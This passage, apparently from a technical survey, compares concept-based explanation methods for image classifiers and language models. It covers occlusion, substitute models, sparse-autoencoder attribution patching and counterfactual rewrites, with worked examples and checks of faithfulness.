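Feng and colleagues interpret the class-conditioned measure as how necessary the concept is for the prediction, and the concept-conditioned measure as how sufficient it is. Those interpretations are too strong, because the value of 0.8 only means that most of the St Bernards stood on grass, and it would be the same if the model ignored grass. A concept such as "outdoors" that appears in 95% of all photographs would also get about 0.9 for almost any class. It helps to compute the same measure with the true labels, as Feng and colleagues do in their graphs, and compare the results.

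They applied this to a logistic regression and a random forest, both with 87% accuracy. Among the images labelled "cat", tails, torsos and legs were more common for the random forest, and eyes were more common for the logistic regression. TCAV could not have made this comparison because a random forest has no gradients or hidden layers.

Feng and colleagues also prove that their measures are related to earlier ones. If the model's predictions replace the true labels, the main term of Yeh and colleagues' completeness score for a single concept is

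½ + ½ Σ |average of h(x) where c(x) = ℓ| × P(c(x) = ℓ)

summed over ℓ = 1 and ℓ = −1. In the example, this is 0.72, the share of predictions that someone could guess from the grass alone. The best guess is "St Bernard" if there is grass and something else if there isn't, which is right for 36 + 36 photographs. Counting gives this number without training a second network.

The connection with TCAV is much weaker. It holds only for the last layer and for the average derivative, whereas TCAV counts how often the derivative is positive. To guarantee agreement within 0.1, the theorem also requires the activations of every image assigned to the class to lie within 3° of the class's weight vector. Real classifiers are unlikely to meet this condition.

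The method needs a concept label for every image. Feng and colleagues used human labels, then tested whether BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about images, could replace them. They asked BLIP-2 about each concept in 11 ways. At the strictest threshold they tried, it was right 81% of the time and found 77% of the concepts that were present.

### Training a substitute model

A substitute model can take many concepts into account at once. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, turn an existing network into one that first scores a set of concepts and then makes its prediction from those scores. The original procedure computes the scores from the network's own activations. For a closed model, another network such as SigLIP has to provide them, and a linear layer learns to reproduce the closed model's outputs:

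f(x) = b + w₁c₁(x) + … + wₖcₖ(x) + e(x)

The weight wᵢ serves as the importance of concept i, and the imitation error e(x) is the part of the output that the substitute fails to reproduce. The explanation leaves out e(x), and whatever causes the error can also distort the weights.

Suppose the closed model in the St Bernard example responds only to the dog's face and outputs 1 for the 40 photographs with that label and 0 for the others. If "grass" is the only concept on the list, the best substitute is

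0.1 + 0.5 × grass

because 60% of the photographs with grass have the label, compared with 10% of those without. Grass gets a weight of 0.5, although removing it from the images would change nothing. This substitute explains only a quarter of the variance, which should warn the user. Adding "St Bernard's face" to the list would reduce the weight of grass to zero.

But a small imitation error doesn't guarantee a correct explanation. If every St Bernard stood on grass and nothing else did, a substitute that used only grass would imitate the model perfectly on those photographs, even if the model relied on the dog's features.

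Yuksekgonul and colleagues report that the conversion doesn't reduce accuracy, but *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) objects that accuracy is often much lower without an extra component that people can't interpret. This component, called a residual, passes the activations directly to the final layer alongside the concept scores. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) gives the formula

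prediction = softmax([concept scores | activations] Wᵀ + b)

and notes that the residual preserves accuracy at the cost of faithfulness to the concepts.

Adding a residual can make the concept weights arbitrary. If a concept score is the dot product a · d of the activations and a concept vector, then a weight of 3 on the concept and nothing on the residual gives the same output as a weight of 0 on the concept and 3d on the residual. Both imitate the model equally well, but the concept appears decisive in the first case and irrelevant in the second. To avoid this, a user can fit the concept weights first and then fit the residual only to what is left over.

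Tokas and Nair found evidence that a poor substitute can give misleading explanations. They trained face classifiers on images with a coloured block that revealed the class, increasing the share of marked images from 0% to 100%. As the classifiers came to rely on the block, the importance of real facial features should have fallen. But with one type of substitute, the weights of these features rose sharply at 100%. They attribute this to the substitute, which produced arbitrarily large weights once the classifier no longer worked on unmarked images.

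*DiConStruct* (2024) trains a substitute to predict the score of a two-class model and includes a causal graph in it, with arrows showing which concepts affect each other and which affect the score. For street scenes, for example, "rain" might affect the score both directly and through "umbrella", while a linear layer would treat the two as separate inputs. The method produces concept scores for individual inputs.

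This approach assumes that the concepts with arrows to the score fully explain the closed model's behaviour. The St Bernard example violates this assumption because the face is missing from the list, and a causal graph doesn't correct that omission. The graph would contain an arrow from grass to the score, which the user might take as stronger evidence than a regression weight.

Training a substitute also takes many more queries than hiding concepts does. In Tokas and Nair's comparison, the classifier had to label up to 162,770 face images to train a substitute. Hide and Seek needed at most 2,600 queries for its 26 concepts.

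### Searching for descriptions that raise the output

UNBOX's search for words that activate a class starts from the description "a picture of a random object". After each generated picture, Carnemolla and colleagues turn the classifier's probability s for the class into instructions for the language model, using two quantities:

trend = s − (moving average of earlier scores)
intensity = max(0, 0.01 − s)

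The trend counts as up or down if it differs from zero by more than 0.0001, and as flat otherwise. The intensity determines how much to change the description. If the moving average is 0.004 and the new score is 0.007, the trend is up and the remaining distance is 0.003. A lookup table turns the two results into a sentence, such as advice to continue in the same direction with small adjustments. One copy of the language model then suggests edits and another applies them, keeping the description to 20 words or fewer.

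The target of 0.01 is ten times what guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes would give. Whenever a description reaches the target, UNBOX splits it into words, draws each meaningful word on its own and scores the result. It keeps the five best words and shows them to the language model in later rounds, along with the last ten descriptions and their suggested edits. The search stops after 1,000 steps or when the classifier has assigned ten images in a row to the class.

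The resulting words can show what a classifier associates with a class. For "snorkel", a ResNet50 responded to water, waves and sea animals, often when no snorkel was present. For "space bar", a vision transformer responded to typing scenes, whether or not the key was visible.

The words also depend on the image generator. A generator prompted with "snorkel" may well draw the sea too, so a high score for the word doesn't show whether the classifier recognised the snorkel or the sea. Carnemolla and colleagues look at the generated images to find such associations. A user could test one by hiding the snorkel or the sea in the generated image and querying the classifier again.

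Carnemolla and colleagues compared the five words for each class with the class's name. The average similarity was 0.64 for the ResNet50 and 0.49 for the vision transformer, compared with 0.03 for random words. These scores show that the search finds the right subject, but similarity to the class name is a poor test of faithfulness. If a classifier recognises snorkels by the water, a correct description should mention water and would score lower. Carnemolla and colleagues make the same point about their lower scores.

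The search works poorly when the classifier relies on something hard to put into words. It failed on "howler monkey", whose ImageNet photographs often contain dense foliage with subtle textures. The search is also slow. Each step takes about 15 seconds on two high-end graphics cards, so a full 1,000-step search takes more than four hours per class.

The procedures differ in what the user must supply and in the kind of evidence they provide.

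| Procedure | Source of the concepts | Queries to the closed model | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide and Seek | the user's list | 100 per concept | effect of hiding a region |
| OCCAM | a language model that sees the image | 1 per image, plus 1 per concept | effect of removing an object |
| UnCLE with LIME or SHAP | a segmentation model | 1 per edited version | effect across combinations of concepts |
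| Feng and colleagues' measures | human or automatic labels | 1 per labelled image | association |
| Post-hoc bottleneck, DiConStruct | a list, scored by another model | 1 per training image | association, with imitation error |
| UNBOX | the search itself | up to 1,000 per class, plus 1 per word tested | which descriptions raise the output |

### What query access gives up

None of these procedures can score a concept that nobody has proposed. With the network that recognised safes partly by watermarks, a user who listed "dial", "handle" and "door" would never test the watermark, and a language model asked to describe the picture might leave it out because it isn't part of the safe. Extracting concepts from activations doesn't depend on anyone thinking of the watermark, although a person still has to recognise it among the results.

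A user who can only query the model can sometimes tell that the list of concepts is incomplete, but not which concept is missing. Suppose the probability of "safe" is 0.9, and hiding every listed concept at once lowers it only to 0.7. Something else in the image must be enough for the prediction, though it could be the outline of the hidden regions. A large drop is less informative because the hidden regions may also contain the unlisted concept.

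Query access also can't reveal the directions a model uses for its concepts, which limits how well the user can predict the model's output on other images. For example, if "wheel" and "plate" share a direction for round objects, replacing a car's wheels with plates might hardly affect the prediction, but a test that only removes wheels wouldn't show this.

A score of zero is ambiguous for the same reason. The model may have no representation of grass, or it may detect grass reliably but not use it for this class. A user with access to the activations could distinguish the two cases by training a classifier for "grass" on them and testing it on new images.

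## Language models with open weights and behind closed interfaces

A user who can read and edit a language model's activations and compute its gradients can combine concept-based explanations with attribution methods in the same ways as for an image model. The main differences are that the input consists of words, which are easier to remove or rewrite than parts of an image, and that the concepts usually come from a sparse autoencoder. A user of a closed model can't extract concepts this way, but can rewrite a text to change one concept and compare the model's answers to the two versions.

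### Coefficients in one pass

A sparse autoencoder is a form of dictionary learning in which a trained encoder computes the coefficients. For each concept, which this literature calls a feature, the encoder takes a dot product with the activations a and replaces a negative result with zero:

uᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · (a − b) + cᵢ)

The decoder then rebuilds the activations from the concept vectors wᵢ, leaving an error ε:

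a = u₁w₁ + … + uₖwₖ + b + ε

The derivative of uᵢ with respect to the activations is eᵢ if the feature is active and zero if it isn't. Ordinary backpropagation can compute this, so gradient maps don't need the implicit differentiation that CRAFT uses for NMF.

However, the encoder's fit is less accurate. For the earlier bank with vectors (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), no encoder of this form can match non-negative least squares for every input, because the correct slope of u₁ depends on whether concept 2 is present, but a single ReLU has the same slope whenever it is active.

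Each feature also has two vectors, which can point in different directions. The encoder vector eᵢ determines when the feature counts as present, so it matters for locating the feature in the input. The decoder vector wᵢ determines what changes when the feature changes, so it matters for measuring the feature's importance.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders of this kind on Pythia-70M, a small open language model. The autoencoders had 64 times as many features as the layer has units. On average, only 54 to 108 features were active at each token in the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its output.

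### Removing a feature or estimating its effect

Ablation, which is occlusion applied to features, measures a feature's effect directly. The user sets uᵢ to zero, reruns the rest of the model and records the change in a number m computed from the output. After the words "The teacher", for example, m could be the difference between the log-probabilities of "are" and "is". Activation patching is similar but replaces uᵢ with u′ᵢ, the feature's value on a second prompt, such as "The teachers".

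Ablation needs a separate run for every active feature at every token. With 100 active features per token, a ten-token prompt needs 1,000 runs for one layer. Attribution patching instead estimates the change from the gradient:

(u′ᵢ − uᵢ) × ∂m/∂uᵢ

Two forward passes, one for each prompt, and one backward pass give this estimate for every feature in every layer. If u′ᵢ is zero, the estimate is gradient times input with the sign reversed.

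Gradient times coefficient can be a badly wrong estimate of a feature's effect when the output levels off. Suppose the output is tanh(u), where u is the feature's coefficient. This function rises steeply near zero and flattens out as it approaches 1. If the coefficient is 3, removing the feature lowers the output by 0.995, but the gradient at 3 is only 0.0099, so the estimated fall is 0.03. *SAGE* (2024) describes this zero-gradient problem and notes that Integrated Gradients improves the estimate.

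Attribution patching makes the opposite error when the feature starts at zero and the user raises it to 3. The gradient at zero is 1, so the method predicts a rise of 3, but the actual rise is 0.995.

| Method | Fall when u goes from 3 to 0 | Rise when u goes from 0 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation or patching (true change) | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 3 |
| Integrated Gradients, 10 steps, one end of the path left out | 1.14 | 0.85 |
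| Integrated Gradients, 10 steps, both ends at half weight | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Relevance patching | 0.995 | 3 |

Marks and colleagues use the version in the third row, which samples the path at the new value but not at the original value. Giving each end half weight takes one more gradient and removes nearly all the error in this example. Their printed formula also omits the division by the number of steps, which would make every score ten times too large but wouldn't change the ranking.

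The extra computation that Integrated Gradients requires grows with both the number of steps and the depth of the model. Features in later layers depend on those in earlier layers, so Marks and colleagues can't process all the layers at once.

*RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduced relevance patching, or RelP, an alternative that takes less compute. It replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, but still needs only two forward runs and one backward run. For common activation functions, it treats the ratio of output to input as a constant. Applied to tanh, this rule gives tanh(3)/3 = 0.332 at u = 3, and multiplying by 3 gives exactly 0.995. As u approaches 0, however, the ratio approaches 1, so RelP makes the same mistake there as the gradient. The result therefore depends on which prompt the user starts from. Jafari and colleagues compute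 the coefficient on the original prompt, while *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) computes it on the altered prompt and estimates the effect of restoring the original activations.

### How close the estimates come

Attribution patching was inaccurate in an early test. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared its estimates with the true effects of patching the connections between a model's components. The estimates explained only 27% of the variance in those effects and were typically about twice as large. In the worst case, the output levelled off as the activation moved towards its new value, as in the right-hand column of the table.

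Results for sparse features were better. Marks and colleagues compared estimated and exact effects for features and error terms in Pythia-70M on 30 sentences. The model had to choose the right verb form after phrases such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb must agree with "athlete". Attribution patching's estimates were generally accurate but sometimes too low, especially in the first layer's MLP (its fully connected part) and in the early residual stream. Integrated Gradients corrected much of this. Marks and colleagues show the comparison as scatter plots without a correlation or an average error, so the size of the remaining errors is unclear.

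Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and RelP with true patching, but for whole components instead of features. They used 100 pairs of prompts such as "Then, Anna and Tom went to the shop. Anna gave a book to", where the model should continue with "Tom". The second prompt in each pair swapped the two names. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, attribution patching had a correlation of 0.006 with true patching, compared with 0.956 for RelP. RelP also did better in the other seven models, from Pythia-70M to Qwen2-7B, although the improvement was smaller for attention outputs.

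A few very large errors can bring a correlation close to zero, so a correlation of 0.006 doesn't necessarily mean that every estimate was useless. In GPT-2 Small, the worst errors were in the first MLP and the residual stream. The result also doesn't carry over directly to sparse features. When Jafari and colleagues used RelP to select features in Pythia-70M, those features preserved about as much of the model's performance as features chosen with ten-step Integrated Gradients. That test measures whether a method finds a good set of features, not whether each score is right.

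Gradient scores can therefore serve as a shortlist. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking the highest-scoring features by ablation or patching. This corrects overestimates, but it can't recover features that the gradient missed. In the tanh example, a feature responsible for almost the whole output might never reach the shortlist. Using Integrated Gradients or RelP for the first ranking reduces that risk, as does adding some features with large coefficients and small gradients.

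Marks and colleagues also tested whether removing the selected features would correct a biased classifier. They trained it to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which gender perfectly predicted profession. Integrated Gradients ranked the features, and a person chose those that seemed relevant only to gender. Removing them raised accuracy on profession from 61.9% to 88.5% on a balanced test set. Accuracy at predicting gender from the classifier's output fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. This is stronger evidence than agreement between two attribution methods, because they changed the model and measured the result.

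### What to do with the error term

The features reconstruct the activations only approximately. In the Pythia-70M autoencoders, the error accounts for 1% to 17% of the variance, depending on the layer. The text of *Sparse Feature Circuits* gives a maximum of 15%, but one attention layer in its results exceeds that.

As in the "shovel" example, the share of variance explained is a poor guide to how much the error matters. In one attention layer, the features explained 87% of the variance, and using only the reconstruction raised the model's prediction loss by 0.03. In one residual layer, they explained 96%, but the loss rose by 0.55, which means the geometric mean probability of the correct next token fell by about 42%.

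Marks and colleagues therefore keep the error in the calculation and score it as if it were another feature. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) does the same. A high score for the error shows that the model relies on something missing from the features, but doesn't identify what is missing. When Marks and colleagues removed the error terms from the residual stream, the model's performance collapsed, while removing those from the attention and MLP outputs did less damage. Jafari and colleagues found the same pattern.

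The software must hold the error fixed while it changes a feature. Suppose a unit has an activation of 10, a reconstruction of 9 and an error of 1. Removing a feature that contributes 4 lowers the reconstruction to 5. If the software then recalculates the error as 10 − 5, the total is still 10, and no feature appears to have any effect. Marks and colleagues prevent this by treating the error as a constant when they compute the features' gradients.

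### From features back to words

A feature's activation at a token doesn't show which words caused it. In "The athlete that the managers like", a feature for singular subjects might be active at "like", just before the model predicts "does" or "do". Highlighting the active token would mark "like", even though "athlete" caused the activation.

To find the cause, the user applies an attribution method to the feature's coefficient at that token. The gradient method backpropagates from the coefficient to the input word vectors, multiplies each vector by its gradient and adds up the products for each word. Relevance propagation also starts from the coefficient but uses its own rules to work backwards. Jafari and colleagues' rules treat attention weights as constants, so they have the same limitation as CP-LRP. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) also explains a single feature's activation,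 but traces it back to earlier features instead of words.

Occlusion needs far less computation here than for images. Removing each word in turn takes 21 runs for a 20-word prompt, however many features the user wants to explain. A 10,000-word document would take 10,001 runs, each much longer, so a user would probably remove sentences or paragraphs instead.

Deleting a word can also make the sentence ungrammatical. Removing "athlete" leaves "The that the managers like", and the feature may respond to the broken grammar. Replacing "athlete" with "athletes" keeps the text grammatical and tests whether the feature responds to the singular. The same replacement can be the baseline for Integrated Gradients.

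### NMF concepts in text classifiers

*COCKATIEL* (Jourdan, Picard and colleagues, 2023) applies CRAFT's approach to text classifiers. It factorises the activations of sentences or clauses with NMF, scores the resulting concepts with total Sobol indices and uses occlusion to find the words behind each concept. Sobol indices and occlusion are both black-box attribution methods, but COCKATIEL still requires editing the model's activations.

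Jourdan and colleagues chose occlusion because an earlier comparison had found it more faithful on text than several gradient methods and Sobol indices. It also avoids having to pass gradients or scores through the attention layers. For each word j and concept k, they compute

φ = (coefficient of k in the sentence) − (coefficient of k without word j)

As printed, their formula fits each concept separately, whereas CRAFT fits them all together, which matters when concepts overlap. For activations of (2, 3, 1) and the bank used above, the joint fit gives coefficients of 2 and 1, while separate fits give 2.5 and 2. The separate fits count the second unit towards both concepts, so a word that affects only that unit will score on both.

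NMF also requires non-negative activations. Jourdan and colleagues met this condition by adding a ReLU to RoBERTa's classification head, then fine-tuning the model. Their claim that COCKATIEL doesn't require training a new model therefore holds only for classifiers that already have a suitable layer.

Jourdan and colleagues tested COCKATIEL's concepts on 994 beer reviews in which people had marked the passages about appearance, aroma, palate and taste. With 20 concepts, COCKATIEL's average F1 score was 47%, compared with 41% for the best alternative. Its precision was lower, at 41% against 44%, although Jourdan and colleagues claim an advantage on precision too. For each aspect, they picked the concept that best matched the annotations on the same reviews, which probably makes the scores higher than they would be on new reviews.

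Jourdan and colleagues found that on film reviews, removing concepts in order of their Sobol indices lowered their RoBERTa model's output faster than removing them at random. This is a weak test because they didn't compare the indices with another attribution method. Only a linear layer seems to follow the concepts in their model. If so, the penultimate-layer theorem applies, and multiplying each concept's coefficient by its weight in that layer would give an optimal ranking with almost no computation.

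### Rewriting a text to change one concept

With a closed language model, the user can rewrite the input so that only one concept changes, then compare the two outputs. If x is the original text and x′ the rewritten one, the concept's effect is

f(x′) − f(x)

Rewriting a text can remove a concept, much as one might remove an object from an image, but it can also reverse the concept, for example by turning praise for the food into a complaint. It also works for concepts that have no particular location in the text, such as politeness or the writer's gender.

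*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck et al., 2022) is a benchmark for testing concept-based explanations. It contains 2,299 restaurant reviews and versions of them in which people changed only what the review conveyed about the food, service, ambiance or noise, for 15,089 texts in total. Five people rated each text from one to five stars. In the paper's toy example, a reviewer praises the lobster and the decor but complains about a rude waiter, and the review is rated four stars. Turning the praise for the lobster into a complaint lowers the rating to two stars, and leaving out the lobster lowers it to three.

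The table shows the average effect of changing each concept from negative to positive. The classifier is BERT, an early language model, fine-tuned to predict the rating.

| Concept | Effect on people's ratings (stars) | Effect on BERT's ratings (stars) |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues consider the two sets of effects well aligned. Both sets have the same order, but the effect of service is about 45% larger for BERT than for people, and the effect of ambiance is 37% larger.

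They then tested whether explanation methods could predict BERT's response to each rewrite without seeing the rewritten text. The simplest method found another real review with the desired combination of concepts and used the difference between BERT's outputs for the two reviews. This matching method needs only query access to BERT but did better than almost every other method, including TCAV and ConceptSHAP, which need the model's weights.

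The comparison disadvantages TCAV, because the matching method was given the direction of the concept change and predicted labels for all four concepts, while TCAV was given neither. TCAV returned the same sensitivities whether the food changed from bad to good or from good to bad, so it couldn't get the sign right in both cases. The result shows that a derivative is a poor substitute for specifying the change, but it doesn't show that access to gradients is useless.

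Human rewrites have limits too. Some edits in CEBaB changed much of the text, so the model may respond to a new tone or length as well as to the concept. A user can measure this effect by rewriting a review without changing any of its concepts. If changing how a review describes the service lowers the model's rating by 1.2 stars and a neutral rewrite lowers it by 0.3, the service probably accounts for only about 0.9 stars of the drop.

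### Training a model to predict the effect

A causal proxy model is a substitute model that learns how another model's answers change when a concept changes. Wu, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, trained a proxy P to imitate a model N in two ways:

P(x) ≈ N(x)
P(x, with the concept changed) ≈ N(x′)

An ordinary proxy learns only the first. The second trains the proxy to use the original text and a description of the change to predict N's answer to the rewritten text. Once trained, the proxy can estimate a concept's effect on a new review without a rewritten version.

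Wu and colleagues tried two ways of specifying the change to the proxy. The first adds a special token to the review, such as one that means "make the service negative". The second reserves some of the proxy's hidden units for service and sets them to the values they take for another review that describes bad service. The proxy then has to store its information about service in those units.

Proxies trained on 19,684 pairs with human rewrites and proxies trained on 74,574 pairs of matched real reviews both achieved the best results on CEBaB at the time. The human rewrites gave the first set of proxies an advantage over the methods in the original comparison, which hadn't trained on any, but the proxies trained on matched reviews didn't use rewrites either.

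A proxy model's weights are available even when the original model is closed. Wu and colleagues use Integrated Gradients to trace the proxy's output back to the input words through the units for one concept, which produces a word map for a concept such as "service". As with any substitute model, the map describes the proxy and not necessarily the original model. The training procedure also compares the two models' full output scores, so a user whose interface returns only labels would have to modify the procedure.

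### Rewrites by language models

A language model can replace people in writing the altered texts. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023) prompted ChatGPT to change one concept while keeping related concepts fixed, and estimated the effects of 24 kinds of change on five models. The user has to pay for each rewrite. In CEBaB, each review has four concepts with two alternative values apiece, so 1,000 reviews would need 8,000 rewrites.

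The same work proposes a matching method that needs rewrites only during training. A separate model learns to represent a text and its rewrite similarly. The user then searches for the real text whose representation is closest to that of the text being explained, and can reuse the closed model's answers to a fixed collection of texts for many explanations.

More recent results suggest that matching is still the best approach, though not a very accurate one. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) built three sets of artificial texts about diseases, job applications and workplace violence. They wrote a causal model of how the concepts affect one another, then had a language model turn the concepts into text. To make a counterfactual, they changed one concept, updated the concepts that depend on it and regenerated the text with everything else fixed.

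Toker and colleagues compared explanation methods on five models. Matching did best overall when it used representations from a model fine-tuned on the same dataset, but they still report substantial room for improvement. The fine-tuned model can be separate from the model being explained, so this approach also suits closed models.

The effects in LIBERTy include indirect effects, unlike those in CEBaB. Suppose education affects work experience, and both affect whether a model recommends an applicant. Rewriting only the education might raise the probability of a recommendation by 0.1. If the applicant's experience also changes as a result, the probability might rise by 0.3. The first number is more useful for finding out what the model responds to in a particular CV, and the second for predicting how its decisions would differ for applicants with different educations.

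Toker and colleagues also found that some models, such as GPT-4o, responded very little to demographic concepts, which they suggest may be due to training against bias. But there's no particular reason to expect a model to reproduce the artificial dataset's effects unless it has learned them from examples, as fine-tuned models can. The result comes from synthetic texts and an older model, so it doesn't show that current models ignore race or gender in real CVs.

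### When the interface returns no probabilities

The average effects on BERT's ratings in the table above use only its most likely rating for each text, not the probabilities, so the same calculation works on any interface that returns a label. BERT's rating fell by an average of 0.23 stars when a review no longer mentioned a pleasant noise level. With 260 pairs of texts, this average would have a standard error of about 0.03 if each rewrite either lowered the rating by one star or left it unchanged.

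Explaining a single text is harder because, as with images, any change that leaves the label the same counts as having zero effect. Several concepts may then tie at zero, so the user can't rank them. CEBaB's matching method has the same limitation if it can compare only labels.

If the model's answers vary, averaging repeated answers gives a graded score. Suppose individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5 stars. With ten answers per version, the difference between their averages has a standard error of 0.22 stars, small enough to detect the 1.9-star effect of food but not a 0.23-star effect of noise. Detecting the smaller effect reliably in one review would take roughly 75 to 100 answers per version.

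## Checking an explanation and comparing results across access levels

The methods in the previous sections return a score or a map even when something has gone wrong. NMF finds concepts in any set of non-negative activations, and masking part of an image nearly always changes the output a little. Four checks can expose such failures. The concept bank is a sensible place to start, because a poor one makes every later result hard to interpret.

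### Comparing the rebuilt output with the real one

The user runs the second half of the network on the rebuilt activations of a few hundred images and compares h(uWᵀ) with f(x). The check fails if the predicted class often changes or the class score changes a lot. In the version of the "shovel" example where the fourth unit counts towards the score, the real output is 12 and the rebuilt output is 10. If another class scores 11 in both cases, the predicted class changes, and the concept scores explain a different prediction from the one the network made on the original image.

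A simple summary is the share of the output that the concepts recover:

[h(uWᵀ) − h(0)] / [f(x) − h(0)]

where h(0) is the output when every activation is zero. In the example this is 10/12, or 83%. It is best to compute the share for each image, because the missing part may raise the score in one image and lower it in another, and an average would hide both errors.

*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by building the reconstruction into the network. The later layers receive only activations rebuilt by a sparse autoencoder, so nothing outside the concept bank can affect the output. The network also uses B-cos layers, which have no bias terms and act as a linear map that depends on the input. As a result, the concept contributions add up exactly to the class score, and the pixel scores to each concept's activation. In one school bus photograph, for example,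 a "yellow" concept contributes 4.3% of the class score.

Such a network passes the check automatically, but the explanation applies to the rebuilt network, not to any network the user started with. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues report competitive accuracy on ImageNet. Two networks with similar accuracy can make different mistakes, so anyone explaining an existing classifier would need to compare the two networks' predictions image by image.

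### Randomising the weights

An explanation of what a network has learned should change when the user replaces the learned weights with random numbers. If the concepts or maps stay much the same, they reflect the images or the method rather than the training.

In an appendix to the CRAFT paper, Fel and colleagues ran their whole procedure on a ResNet50V2 with random weights and looked at the three most important concepts for "chain saw". With trained weights, the concepts included the engine, the saw blade and a tree trunk. With random weights, they mostly grouped image crops by colour. Fel and colleagues conclude that CRAFT passes the check. Their evidence is a visual comparison for one class, but the difference is large.

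The experiment also shows that even an untrained network produces groups of similar-looking crops. Such a group is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned a concept, especially if the crops share a colour.

Randomising one half of the network at a time makes the check more precise. The concept bank and the concept attribution maps depend only on g, so randomising h should change only the importance scores. If a concept's map also changes, the software is probably computing attributions for the class score instead of the concept.

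People who can only query a model can't randomise its weights, but they can run the same procedure on an open classifier with random weights. With Hide and Seek, the masked regions would be identical, because SigLIP chooses them without using the classifier. The same is true of OCCAM, whose regions come from Gemma 3 and SAM 3, so with both methods only the scores can provide evidence about the closed model.

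### Comparing gradient and perturbation maps

The user makes two maps for the same concept, for example with SmoothGrad and occlusion, and averages both onto the same coarse grid so that pixel noise doesn't dominate. On a 7 by 7 grid, the user can count how many of the five highest cells in one map are also among the five highest in the other. Two unrelated maps would share about 0.5 of these cells on average, so an overlap of three or four is good agreement and an overlap of zero or one is a failure.

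When the gradient and occlusion maps disagree, repeating the occlusion with grey, black and blurred patches helps find the cause. If the three occlusion maps differ, the patches themselves are probably affecting the result. If they agree with each other but not with the gradient map, the gradient is more likely to be the cause, either because it is noisy or because the concept's coefficient hardly responds to small changes.

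*VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) combines the two families in a single procedure. It treats each unit in the last layer as a possible concept and uses Grad-CAM's gradient-based map to suggest which region of the image activates that unit. It then blurs the region and accepts it if the unit's activation falls below a threshold. Otherwise, it adds weaker parts of the map to the region and tries again. If Grad-CAM fails altogether, it switches to another method, such as Score-CAM.

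The threshold makes some regions much easier to accept than others. For each class, Geng and colleagues set it at the unit's lowest activation among the images where the unit helped explain the prediction. If the threshold is 2, blurring almost any patch could bring the unit below it in an image with an activation of 2.1, but in an image with an activation of 8, the blur would have to remove three quarters of the activation. The search also keeps enlarging the region until it succeeds, so a region may be accepted only because it is large.

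### Removing a random region of the same size

The user can test whether size alone explains an effect by moving the mask to random positions in the image, filling it in the same way and recording how much the output falls each time. Suppose hiding a beak lowers the probability of "macaw" by 0.10. If 20 random regions of the same shape lower it by 0.03 on average and never by more than 0.06, the beak matters beyond its size. A randomly placed region would have a 1 in 21 chance, or about 5%, of lowering the probability more than 20 others. If several of the random regions lower it by 0.10 or more, the beak fails the check, and size alone may explain its effect.

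Random positions often land on the background, which makes the control too easy to beat. If the concept is part of an object, the user can place the random regions elsewhere on the same object. Very large regions are difficult to control for because they overlap. Two regions that each cover 60% of an image must share at least a fifth of the image, so the random region always hides part of the concept.

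Parchami-Araghi and colleagues use a similar control to score concept maps. They average the features of DINOv2, a separate vision model, over the area a concept's map marks, and measure how similar these averages are across images. They then subtract the similarity they get with random maps. A result near zero means the concept's map is no more consistent than random maps. A high result shows that the map marks similar things in different images, but it doesn't show that the network uses them.

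| Check | Access needed | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Compare h(uWᵀ) with f(x) | activation editing | the label or score changes |
| Randomise the weights | the weights | the explanation stays the same |
| Compare gradient and perturbation maps | gradient access | the maps overlap no more than chance |
| Remove random regions of equal area | query access | they lower the output as much as the concept does |

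With a closed model, only the random-region check is possible. Explanations of closed models are therefore harder to verify as well as less detailed.

### Hide and Seek against TCAV

Tokas and Nair tested whether a method that only queries a model can match TCAV. They trained three kinds of network on two datasets. For CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, they used two classes ("attractive" and "male") and 26 concepts, which gave 52 pairs of concept and class. For COCO-Stuff, a set of everyday scenes, they used 20 classes and 103 concepts, which gave 2,060 pairs.

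The ground truth for each concept is the average fall in the class probability when its true region is painted black in 100 images. People had outlined the regions in the faces, and a segmentation system outlined those in the everyday scenes. The table shows the rank correlation between each method's scores and this ground truth, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The PCBM column is for the version that gets its concepts from CLIP.

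| Network and dataset | TCAV | PCBM | Hide and Seek |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CelebA | 0.319 | 0.149 | 0.615 |
| ViT, CelebA | 0.213 | 0.142 | 0.507 |
| ConvNeXt, CelebA | 0.192 | 0.201 | 0.421 |
| ResNet18, COCO-Stuff | 0.030 | 0.168 | 0.315 |
| ViT, COCO-Stuff | 0.085 | 0.199 | 0.342 |
| ConvNeXt, COCO-Stuff | 0.117 | 0.214 | 0.257 |

Hide and Seek comes first in every row, although its correlation of about 0.3 on COCO-Stuff means it still ranks many concepts in the wrong order. The CelebA figures are also less precise than 52 pairs might suggest. The 0.615 is the average of 0.702 for "attractive" and 0.528 for "male", each based on 26 concepts. For unrelated rankings of 26 concepts, the correlation has a standard error of 0.2, so TCAV's 0.160 for "male" could easily be due to chance.

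The lead on ResNet18 probably overstates the method's advantage. Tokas and Nair chose the vision-language model, the number of images and the masking threshold partly by checking which settings gave results that agreed best with the same ground truth, and they compared the vision-language models on ResNet18. Replacing SigLIP with CLIP and keeping the other settings unchanged lowers the correlation on CelebA from 0.615 to 0.237, below TCAV's. The results for the other two networks are a better guide because the settings weren't chosen on those networks.

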